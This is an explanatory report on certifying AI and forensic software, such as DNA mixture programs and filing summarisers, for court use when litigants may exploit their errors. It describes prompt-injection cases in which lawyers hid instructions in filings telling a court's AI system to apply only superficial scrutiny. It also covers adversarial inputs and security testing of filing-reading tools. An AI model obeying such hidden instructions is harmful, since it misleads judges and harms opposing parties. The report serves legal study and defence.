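# Certifying AI systems for legal proceedings in which the parties may exploit their errors

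## What does it mean to certify an AI system that opposing parties will use?

A body certifies an AI system for legal proceedings when it formally states that the system passed a defined test and that people may rely on it for a stated purpose in later cases. Courts, arbitrators and litigants already use AI systems to match DNA, transcribe recordings, translate testimony, sort documents and summarise filings. In Brazil, lawyers hid text in a filing that told the court's AI system to apply only superficial legal scrutiny. The system flagged the text and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

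Most product tests assume that users want the product to work. In a trial or an arbitration, each side gains from some of the errors a system makes and may try to find, cause or hide them. Such a participant is a motivated party. A system must pass an acceptance test before anyone uses it for the stated purpose. The test stays fixed once the system has passed, but parties in later cases can still look for anything it did not cover.

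### Who does what in an adversarial proceeding

An adversarial proceeding is a trial, arbitration or hearing in which opposing parties present their cases to a neutral decider. In a US criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The defence doesn't have to prove anything, and its lawyers' job is to test the prosecution's evidence. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) compares them to "white hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses in a computer system. In most civil cases, the claimant must show only that its account is more likely true than not. In arbitration, the parties agree on a private decider, who usually applies looser rules of evidence.

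The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, the side offering expert testimony must first show the judge that the method is reliable. The jury then decides how much weight to give the evidence. As Abebe and colleagues explain, the rules favour admitting imperfect evidence, on the theory that jurors will discount it once the other side has exposed its flaws. That theory depends on the other side having the means to expose them early, because the defence may need to test the software before advising on a plea.

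A neutral expert could fill some of the gap. Rule 706 of the same federal rules lets a court appoint one, paid from public funds in criminal cases and by the parties in most civil ones, and each party may still call its own experts. Judges rarely use this power, and Cecil and Willging's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a Federal Judicial Center study, examines why. Most of what a judge hears about software therefore comes from witnesses chosen by one side. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the US federal courts' manual on scientific evidence, expect the side that offers AI evidence to press for as few preliminary requirements as possible, and its opponent to demand the algorithm, the training and test data, and an account of what the model weighs.

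### The four roles

Some tools produce evidence. DNA mixture software, or probabilistic genotyping, compares DNA from a crime scene, where several people may have left traces, with a sample from a known person. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA pattern, if this person contributed) ÷ P(DNA pattern, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the pattern is a thousand times more probable if the person contributed than if they did not. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are a thousand to one. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the person did not contribute. The programs US laboratories use most are STRmix and TrueAllele, and STRmix's creator says it has been used in over 220,000 cases worldwide. The work is only partly automatic. In one federal case, according to Criminal Legal News, the analyst believed that five people had left DNA on a gun and entered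 that number into STRmix, which returned a figure of 540 million against the defendant. Face matching and gunshot detection have the same role.

When AI systems transcribe or translate the record, their errors are passed on because later readers work from the text and seldom go back to the audio or the original language. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Connecticut judge used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision, which he cited in support of sanctioning a litigant who had hidden instructions to AI systems in court papers.

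Lawyers use sorting tools mostly in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The tools help them find these documents and hold back privileged material. Other tools help with decisions by summarising filings for a judge or drafting an award for an arbitrator, and their output goes straight to the person who rules.

| Role | Who supplies the input | Who operates it | Who gains from which error |
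|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (DNA, faces, gunshots) | Police and laboratory, from the scene and the suspect | Laboratory analyst, police or vendor | Prosecution from a false match; defendant from a missed one |
| Record (transcription, translation) | Whoever speaks or writes, including witnesses and parties | Court, or the party offering the recording | A speaker from a lost admission; the opponent from an invented one |
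| Sorting documents | The party that holds the documents | That party's lawyers or contractor | The holder from a missed damaging document; the opponent from a privileged one let through |
| Helping decide (summaries, draft awards) | Both sides, through their filings | Judge, clerk or arbitrator | Either side from an omission of the other's best point |

The danger depends heavily on the second column. A defendant can do little to a DNA sample once the police have it, but a litigant writes every word of the filing that a summarising tool will read. The third column matters because whoever operates a tool can often run it several times in private and show the court only one result.

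### What a motivated party can do

A party can shape the input to an AI system. The usual way to do this with a tool that reads documents is prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that the system treats it as an instruction. The equivalent for transcription or face matching is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. The Connecticut judge thought the exposure was wide, writing that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector".

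A party can also choose the tool, setting or run that gives the most favourable result, without changing the input. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a criminal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same DNA evidence. Both gave likelihood ratios in favour of the defendant not having contributed, but STRmix's was 24 and TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson attributed the gap to differences in modelling, thresholds and estimated mixture proportions.

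TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, had a simpler explanation for the disagreement, which was that STRmix had received too little data. DNA instruments record peaks of varying height, and most programs ignore peaks below a threshold, since small ones may be noise. In their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) ran STRmix on the same data at thresholds from 0 to 90 units. The ratio against the defendant's having contributed went from 3.35 at a threshold of 90 to 30.5 million at a threshold of 20. A motivated party could exploit a setting that changes the ratio by a factor of about nine million, although a court would probably not accept every threshold in that range.

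Such gaps are the exception. *A tale of two PG systems* (2024) compared the same two programs on 48 mock samples and found that they reached the same verdict (supportive, non-supportive or inconclusive) in about 91% of comparisons. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that EuroForMix, an open-source program, generally came within a factor of ten of STRmix on mixtures. The choice of program matters in the remaining cases, and many of these probably involve faint or crowded samples, which are the most likely to lead to a dispute.

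When a party chooses which run of a language model to use, it also chooses the prompt. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered a plaintiff to disclose the AI prompts its expert witness had used to narrow the defendants' documents to a working subset, because the narrowing was part of the expert's method (Mayer Brown, 2026). The plaintiff had argued that an agreement protecting the expert's notes and drafts also covered the prompts, and it has objected to the order. Without such disclosure, the other side cannot know how many versions of the prompt the expert tried.

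Finally, a party can attack a sound output as unreliable. A defendant who needs only a reasonable doubt can gain from such an attack even if it proves nothing. In a New York State Courts case ruled on in 2025, the defendant had asked the judge to exclude DNA testimony or, failing that, to tell jurors the laboratory's own error rates for three- and four-person mixtures. That request is fair if the rates bear on his sample, but otherwise they would distract the jurors. Baker and Hobart report a related worry among scholars that a litigant may falsely call a genuine recording a deepfake and jurors may believe it.

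Prosecutors can do the same. In the case Thompson described, the defendant had asked for the DNA testing, and Cybergenetics' *Response to Thompson article in the Journal of Forensic Sciences* (2023) accuses the prosecutor of hiring Thompson to block a result that helped the defence. The case never reached trial, because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant took a plea. Nobody outside the case knows for certain who handled the drug packages, so nobody can say which program gave the better number or whether the output Thompson attacked was sound.

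The vendor is not a party, but it wants its product to pass, whichever side the product helps. TrueAllele helped the defence here and helps prosecutors elsewhere. Abebe and colleagues looked at eight validation studies of TrueAllele that a government review had listed. Mark Perlin, the company's chief executive, co-authored seven, and the eighth includes thanks to him and two employees for their guidance. Perlin and colleagues respond that he gave a presidential advisory panel 34 validation studies, 14 of which dealt specifically with false incrimination. More studies do not answer the objection that the studies are not independent if people with the same stake chose the test samples.

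### False positives, false negatives and error rates

Suppose a laboratory runs a DNA program on 1,000 comparisons for which it already knows the truth. The person contributed to the mixture in 400 of them and did not in the other 600. The laboratory counts any ratio above a chosen cut-off as a match. The program reports a match for 6 of the 600 non-contributors, a false positive rate of 1%, and misses 40 of the 400 contributors, a false negative rate of 10%. The overall error rate is 46 in 1,000, or 4.6%. For a tool that sorts documents, the same arithmetic gives recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. A tool that misses 40 of 400 relevant documents has a recall of 90%.

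If the laboratory instead tests 100 contributors and 900 non-contributors, and the program's error rate for each group stays the same, the program makes 10 false negatives and 9 false positives. The overall error rate drops to 1.9%, but 9 of the 99 reported matches are now false, compared with 6 of 366 before. A vendor can therefore lower the overall error rate by changing the mix of contributors and non-contributors in the test.

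An error rate is therefore the share of wrong answers on a stated set of cases. Baker and Hobart give the example of the FBI's face-matching system, which has a match rate of 86% when it compares an image with at least fifty candidates from state driving-licence databases. They would not expect the same accuracy on the population of another country.

### Validation, certification, admissibility and security testing

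People often treat these four as stages of one approval, and a tool can have one without the others.

A validation study measures a tool's errors on samples whose true answers the testers know. The largest for STRmix pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. According to Criminal Legal News, the developers found the program reliable for up to five contributors if the person in question contributed at least 20% of the DNA. With five contributors, 20% is an equal share, and the analyst must estimate both the number of contributors and the person's share from the evidence. PCAST, the council of scientists that advised President Obama, found that studies of complex DNA mixtures had covered only a limited range of sample types.

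When a body certifies a product, later users rely on its judgment without repeating the test. Baker and Hobart doubt that this can work for AI. In their view, AI is not something that courts can have "validated once and generally adopted", and they describe the existing operating standards as voluntary. DNA software has come closer to this kind of certification. New York's Commission on Forensic Science issued a binding recommendation that laboratories in the state use STRmix.

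An admissibility ruling settles whether one result may be used in one case, and it can go against a program that has been validated and recommended. *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, an account by the vendor, STRmix, describes such a ruling in a 2016 New York prosecution. The judge accepted that the developers had validated the program and that scientists generally accepted it, and he cited the Commission's recommendation. He still excluded the result, a likelihood ratio of 526,000. The state police laboratory that processed the samples had never validated STRmix on its own work, and the prosecution's expert had used settings from other US laboratories.

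In a security test, someone takes the attacker's role and tries to make the system fail. The result means little without the attack budget, which is the time, money, access and number of tries the attacker had. A validation study measures how often a tool errs on samples the study's designers collected, and a tool can do well on those and still fail on the first input an opponent builds against it. The attacks to try depend on the tool's role. For DNA software, the tester would mostly vary the thresholds, the assumed number of contributors and the choice of program, within what an expert could defend under oath. For a tool that reads filings, the tester would write filings intended to make it fail.

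## What must an AI system pass before a court relies on it?

A court can come to rely on an AI system in two ways. A party may offer the system's output as evidence, and the judge decides whether to admit it in that case. Or the court may adopt a system for its own work, such as transcribing hearings or summarising filings, and an official approves it for every case that follows. The rules for admission and approval mostly address accidental causes of error, such as skewed training data, untrained operators and plain mistakes. Only some of them address people who want the tool to fail.

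### Output that an expert presents

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear an expert on an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court held that a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field before experts can testify based on it. New York and several other states still use this test. It spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but in a young field many of the specialists whose acceptance counts may work for the vendor or its customers.

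The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Federal judges must now assess reliability themselves. The Court suggested five factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has tested it
- whether the method has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
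- whether standards control how people operate it
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

No factor is decisive, and a judge may use others.

Rule 702 sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets each one. Many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. The amendment matters for software because jurors are poorly placed to judge whether an analyst chose a reasonable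 threshold.

PCAST's 2016 report on forensic science split reliability into two parts. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit the intended use. It has validity as applied if the analyst was able to use the method reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claimed no more for the result than the studies support. PCAST matched these to Rule 702's requirements that methods be reliable and that they be reliably applied. For DNA mixture software, it also wanted studies by several groups with no ties to the developers.

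A vendor can establish foundational validity once, and every later customer can cite the same studies. Validity as applied must be established again in each case, and a motivated party has opportunities to influence the result when an analyst picks the threshold, the number of contributors or the prompt.

Judges have begun to examine AI in the same way. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute decided in 2024, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation. He couldn't recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents. The law professor who drafts texts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules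 (2026) cites both cases in its May agenda book as evidence that courts can apply Rule 702 to AI when an expert testifies.

*Daubert* and Rule 702 assume an opponent who attacks the testimony in court, but they don't require the party offering the evidence to show that anyone tried to break the method beforehand. A judge could consider such an attempt when deciding whether the method has been tested, but could also accept a study in which no sample was designed to fool the method.

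### Output that arrives without an expert

Rule 702 applies to people who testify as experts. A police officer who submits a photograph to a face-matching program and reads out the name it returns may know nothing about how the program works. The prosecution can then try to use Rule 901(b)(9), which requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the process produces an accurate result.

That standard is low. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman had posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own home and followed it to the defendant's residence. She couldn't explain how it worked, but she had tested one by posting it to her brother. The appeals court accepted this as a sufficient foundation.

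A party can sometimes do without the witness as well, because Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person's certificate authenticate a computer-generated record. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had taken from the encrypted phone service Sky ECC. Their certificate stated that the files came from a storage medium holding police data. The defendant's experts argued that someone had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets and had modified them several times. The judge refused to admit them without further proof of accuracy, because the certificate did not show how the data got onto the storage medium.

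Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) set out the text in August and invited comments until 16 February 2026. Under the rule, when a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness, the judge could have admitted the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule would have exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

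The Committee counted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, a client note from the law firm Baker Botts, gives a total of more than 70.

Some critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that applauded the rule's aim, argued that its text would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Lawyers could read a rule about AI output offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. Other critics thought "machine-generated" was so broad that it might cover emails and faxes, and "simple scientific instruments" was too vague. Several wanted a duty to give the other side notice.

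At the January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness argued that the Committee should write separate standards for models and algorithms because Rule 702's vocabulary, written for human experts, does not translate to them. The reporter replied that the same software would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it. That seems right, and a party could exploit the difference by choosing the easier route.

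The same witness had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the Committee that defenders already see AI analysis offered without one. The two accounts may be compatible, since the reported cases that worry the reporter involve trackers and face matching, not generative AI. In one, a man brought a civil suit after St Louis police jailed him largely because of a wrong face match, made by officers with no training in the software. The American College of Trial Lawyers didn't think the rule premature. In its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the chair of its evidence committee supports the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

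### The redraft of May 2026

The reporter brought three new versions to the Committee's meeting on 7 May 2026. They differed on whether a party would always need an expert to establish reliability, and whether that expert would also have to face the jury. Members preferred a middle version. It keeps Rule 702's four requirements and works as follows:

1. The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.
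2. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof of reliability. The draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.
3. The party must give its opponent reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair opportunity to respond.

The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with a federal statute's definition of AI and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the rule from the start, understood "provide" to mean that the expert would not always have to testify. She pointed out that courts already accept affidavits at *Daubert* hearings. If she is right, a party could meet the expert requirement with an affidavit from an expert whom nobody cross-examines.

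The Committee's draft note, which lists what a judge would usually consider, contains the most useful material for designing an acceptance test. Each item also limits something a motivated party might do, although the Committee did not present the items that way.

| What the judge would consider | What a motivated party could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represent the population in the case | Offer a tool trained mostly on other people |
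| Whether anyone validated the process in circumstances similar to the case | Rely on a study of easier cases |
| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output | Present one run and discard the rest |
| Whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access, for instance through research licences | Keep critics away from the program |
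| Whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works | Conceal a weak step behind trade secrecy |

In its note, the Committee names the dangers of use for unintended purposes, analytical error, bias in the data and lack of interpretability, but not deliberate manipulation of the input. A judge could still address manipulation through the requirement of similar circumstances. If a party wrote or recorded the input knowing that a particular system would process it, a study of inputs from people without that knowledge was arguably not conducted in similar circumstances.

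The exception for other proof is the weakest part. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) shows that members had discussed the role of validation studies the previous November. The draft note at that stage described the standards as difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without an expert. The May version is stricter and describes them as "ordinarily" impossible to meet without one. Still, a vendor with many favourable studies on samples it chose itself would be the most likely to use the exception.

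Admission also does not settle how the opponent can challenge an AI output at trial, where there may be no witness who can explain it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group that lobbies on civil procedure, asks the Committee whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges the problem and suggests that opponents bring their own data and experts or point to inconsistent outputs. It also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

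The Committee agreed that such a large rewrite needed a new round of public comment, but decided to have AI specialists and litigators examine the draft first. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, a summary of the official notice, gives the date of the meeting as 15 October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described a project held up by concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. The Standing Committee, which must approve a proposal before it is published, next meets on 5 January 2027.

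### Hearsay, no new rule, or disclosure

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his article, which proposes treating an AI system's output as hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the speaker asserted. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they make exceptions for statements whose circumstances suggest they are trustworthy. Under Bellin's proposal, the officer could repeat ChatGPT's conclusion only if hearsay law allowed it.

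The Committee had put hearsay aside because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin instead relies on the hearsay exceptions, which already sort the statements that courts should admit from those they should not. This approach helps against motivated parties because judges who apply the exception for business records already consider who prepared a record and why. Since *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a Supreme Court case about a railway's accident report, they have been suspicious of records that a company prepares with litigation in mind. A judge could be equally suspicious of an AI output that a party generated for trial. But exceptions based on how people behave may fit software badly, and a model can be inaccurate even when it is used for a trustworthy purpose.

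The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707 at all. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the Committee that parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still an anticipated problem, and that judges could already demand experts or further information under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Roth observed that under current law a judge could admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite, a program for extracting and analysing phone data, through a lay witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702. An alert judge can ask for more, as the judge in *Gogic* did, but without a rule the opponent cannot insist on more, which is a serious weakness when the evidence is against a criminal defendant.

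Ontario has concentrated on disclosure. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft civil rules that the province's rules committee had sent to the attorney general, with revised text expected in November. When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require it to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. If the court found undisclosed AI-generated material, it would presume the material is inadmissible.

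Whether a party must disclose its prompts was a difficult question. A prompt's wording can materially change the answer. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gave the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's lack of productivity. But prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and lawyers may claim privilege over them. The draft therefore lets a party withhold its prompts and lets the judge refuse the evidence if it does. In May 2026, by contrast, an American magistrate judge ordered an expert's prompts disclosed.

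Ontario's drafters assume that whoever operates the tool may steer it, but their protection depends on what a judge asks for. A party that discloses its final prompt may not have disclosed the ones it tried and abandoned.

### England's presumption and the Horizon cases

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party relying on a computer-generated document to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The older common-law presumption then applied.

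The presumption that computers work properly means that nobody has to prove in court that every till and spreadsheet does. Its harm became clear when the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, using data from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the missing money as theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. A defendant who blamed the software had to find evidence against it, while Fujitsu held the log of known errors and the Post Office controlled what it disclosed.

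In 2019, after hundreds of former branch operators sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

Horizon produced these results without sabotage. The Post Office recovered supposed losses from the people it accused, so it gained from the errors and had little reason to look for them. The presumption that the computer was working correctly left the accused to look for errors, although they had the least access to the system.

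In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April. The Ministry wanted to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device only captures, such as photographs or text messages, so it faced much the same problem of definition as the American drafters. Any replacement for the presumption must also specify what the party with the software has to hand over, since a defendant who cannot see the error log would gain little from a change in the burden alone.

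### What must a challenger show first?

The Advisory Committee's draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, offers a more developed way to handle a challenge. Normally a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that a recording is what the party says it is, and a witness who recognises the people in a video can provide it. But if generative AI made the video, the witness may sincerely recognise someone who was never there.

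Under the draft, a party who claims that AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support a finding that it did. If the challenger does so, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must normally give notice before trial, and can still argue fabrication to the jury if the judge admits the item.

The drafters raised the standard because almost anyone can now make a convincing fake. They required challengers to give some initial ground because litigants may also claim that genuine recordings are deepfakes. The Committee is still unsure that it needs the rule. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 reported a deepfake challenge. Of the judges who had not faced one, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, much as the draft does. The Committee held the draft back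 for the same October meeting as Rule 707.

A certified AI tool's certificate could stand until the opposing party produced evidence that the tool fails on cases like the one being tried. The party relying on the tool would then have to prove that it is reliable for that case, without using the certificate as proof. Courts would not have to re-examine every validation study in every trial, but they could still consider a specific weakness.

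The threshold is hard to set. Shapiro asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable, and the reporter suggested clues such as the device on which the item was found. Judge Jesse Furman, the Committee's chair, worried instead that a defendant might meet the threshold simply by swearing that he was not the person in the video. With software, the threshold is more likely to be too high. A defendant knows whether he was in the room where a video was supposedly shot, but not whether a program discarded a faint DNA peak. The Horizon defendants could not see the errors that had produced their shortfalls. A similar rule for AI tools would be fair only if the challenger could examine the tool before having to show that something was wrong with it.

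### Approving a court's own tools in the European Union

When a court adopts a tool for its own use, there may be no hearing at which a party can object, so the approval matters more. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if judicial authorities use them to help research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternative dispute resolution.

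It does not extend to purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments. A provider (the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) may also conclude that its tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Some transcription and translation tools may be excluded on these grounds, even though a judge who reads their output relies on them for the facts.

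Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act's examples include poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err.

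In Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators assumed an attacker more explicitly than the American drafters of Rule 707 did. It is less certain that they pictured a litigant. A party has every right to file a brief, so it is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". The article's reference to inputs designed to cause a mistake still probably covers a filing with hidden instructions. It is much harder to apply Article 15 to a brief that hides nothing but was tested repeatedly to get a favourable summary from the court's system.

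The Act also largely lets providers decide whether they have done enough. For AI used in the administration of justice, Article 43 requires a conformity assessment by internal control. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outside body takes part, though one may for some biometric systems. A court that builds a tool and puts it into service for its own use can be the provider, and would then assess its own work. The parties have no role in the assessment, and the Act does not specify how much time, access or skill an attacker must have had in the tests.

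These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the date for the Act's listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). Systems already on the market may have longer. The amendment clarified the scope of their grace period (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and the Act as passed in 2024 gave older systems intended for public authorities until August 2030.

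### India's draft regulations

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment on 3 June, would require a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment before a court approves any AI system. The assessment must cover the system's training data, its cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and the risks of bias, error, hallucination and misuse in the relevant judicial setting. The misuse category could cover litigants who deliberately exploit the system's errors, though the draft doesn't mention them.

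Testing is optional under Regulation 36. The approving authority may "in suitable cases" direct a trial in an isolated environment, with documented measures of accuracy, reliability, fairness, explainability, cybersecurity and compatibility with court processes. No court may use the outputs in a real decision during the trial. The measures do not explicitly cover hostile inputs from parties, so an official who wanted to test for them would have to do so under reliability or cybersecurity.

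Audits, by contrast, are compulsory. Regulation 38 requires technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year, and Regulation 48 adds yearly cybersecurity audits. The results go into a register, which courts may publish subject to confidentiality and security. Vendors must allow inspection of their systems and provide full documentation of the architecture and training data. American defendants usually get to see far less.

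Only the courts would see it, however. The audits must be "in-house", and no one may share source code, algorithms or datasets with a third party for an audit outside court premises. A generous reading might allow an independent expert to work on court premises, but the parties would have no right to send one. Under the draft, the judiciary would also develop, approve and audit the tools, so the auditors may be reviewing their own institution's choices. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* expresses doubt that Indian courts have the technical capacity for regular specialist audits, citing a February 2026 report that found AI adoption in the courts largely ad hoc and poorly documented.

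The draft contains one true certificate, which covers tools that perform only administrative functions, such as scheduling hearings and checking new filings for defects. Officers must normally take reasonable care to verify an AI output before they use it, but they need not do so if the court's AI Secretariat has certified such a tool as reliable. Litigants write the filings, and some would gain from a delay or a missed defect. The certificate would therefore remove the advance human check from a tool that some litigants have reason to exploit.

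India's regulations on AI in courts were still a draft in mid-September 2026, after the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) extended the consultation in June. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, published that month, found almost nothing in the draft on how parties and their lawyers may use AI, apart from a disclosure rule. The draft's complaint procedure has a similar gap. A party harmed by a prohibited use, such as scoring a defendant's flight risk, has the right to apply to the court concerned, but a party harmed because an approved tool misread a filing would depend on whatever procedure the High Court chose to create, or on remedies under existing law.

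## What did opposing parties find when they tested forensic software?

Under India's draft, litigants could not inspect the software that a court uses on their filings. In a few American criminal cases, however, defense experts have read the source code (the human-readable text of a program) of tools that prosecutors were using. In one DNA program, an expert found a function that its makers had not disclosed, and reviewers of a breath-testing machine found faults that changed results. Experts who examined STRmix, the most widely used DNA program in the United States, found no such faults.

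### From a DNA profile to a likelihood ratio

A laboratory copies the DNA in a sample at chosen locations, called loci, where people differ in how often a short sequence repeats. Each variant, or allele, is named for its number of repeats, and a person inherits one from each parent. An instrument plots the alleles as peaks on a graph, with taller peaks for more DNA. One person's sample shows at most two true peaks per locus, but a mixture from three people can show up to six, and the graph doesn't identify whose they are. Samples with little DNA are even harder to interpret, because a real allele may leave no visible peak (drop-out) and a stray fragment may add one (drop-in).

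The analyst gives the software the peaks and an estimate of how many people contributed, and later the profile of the person of interest. The software then compares two hypotheses. For a four-person mixture, the first is usually that the DNA came from the defendant and three unknown, unrelated people, and the second that it came from four unknown, unrelated people.

Suppose a stain contains DNA from the victim and one other person. At one locus it shows alleles 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the victim has 10 and 12. The other person must have 14 and 16, as the defendant does. If the defendant contributed, the probability of seeing these alleles is 1, ignoring noise. If 14 makes up 10% of the alleles in the population and 16 makes up 5%, the probability that a random person has both is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. Ratios from separate loci multiply, so three loci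 like this one give a ratio of one million.

With a faint sample, the answer depends on assumptions about drop-out. Suppose a trace from one person shows only allele 14. The defendant, with 14 and 16, can be the source only if his 16 dropped out. Say the software gives that a probability of 0.3, and calculates that someone with two copies of 14 would produce the same graph with probability 0.7. In the population, 1% of people have two copies of 14 and 18% have one:

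LR = 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.18) ≈ 4.9

If the settings make drop-out much rarer, at 0.005, the same arithmetic gives 0.63, and the evidence points slightly away from him.

Real programs weigh far more combinations. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, explained the process in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court ruling on DNA evidence in a quadruple murder case. STRmix searches through possible sets of profiles and keeps those that explain the peaks well. It runs eight searches at once, and about 90% of the time they all end up in similar places. Otherwise one ends up elsewhere, and the analyst can tell from a diagnostic number that the result needs another look. Buckleton called the usual cut-off for that number "arbitrary".

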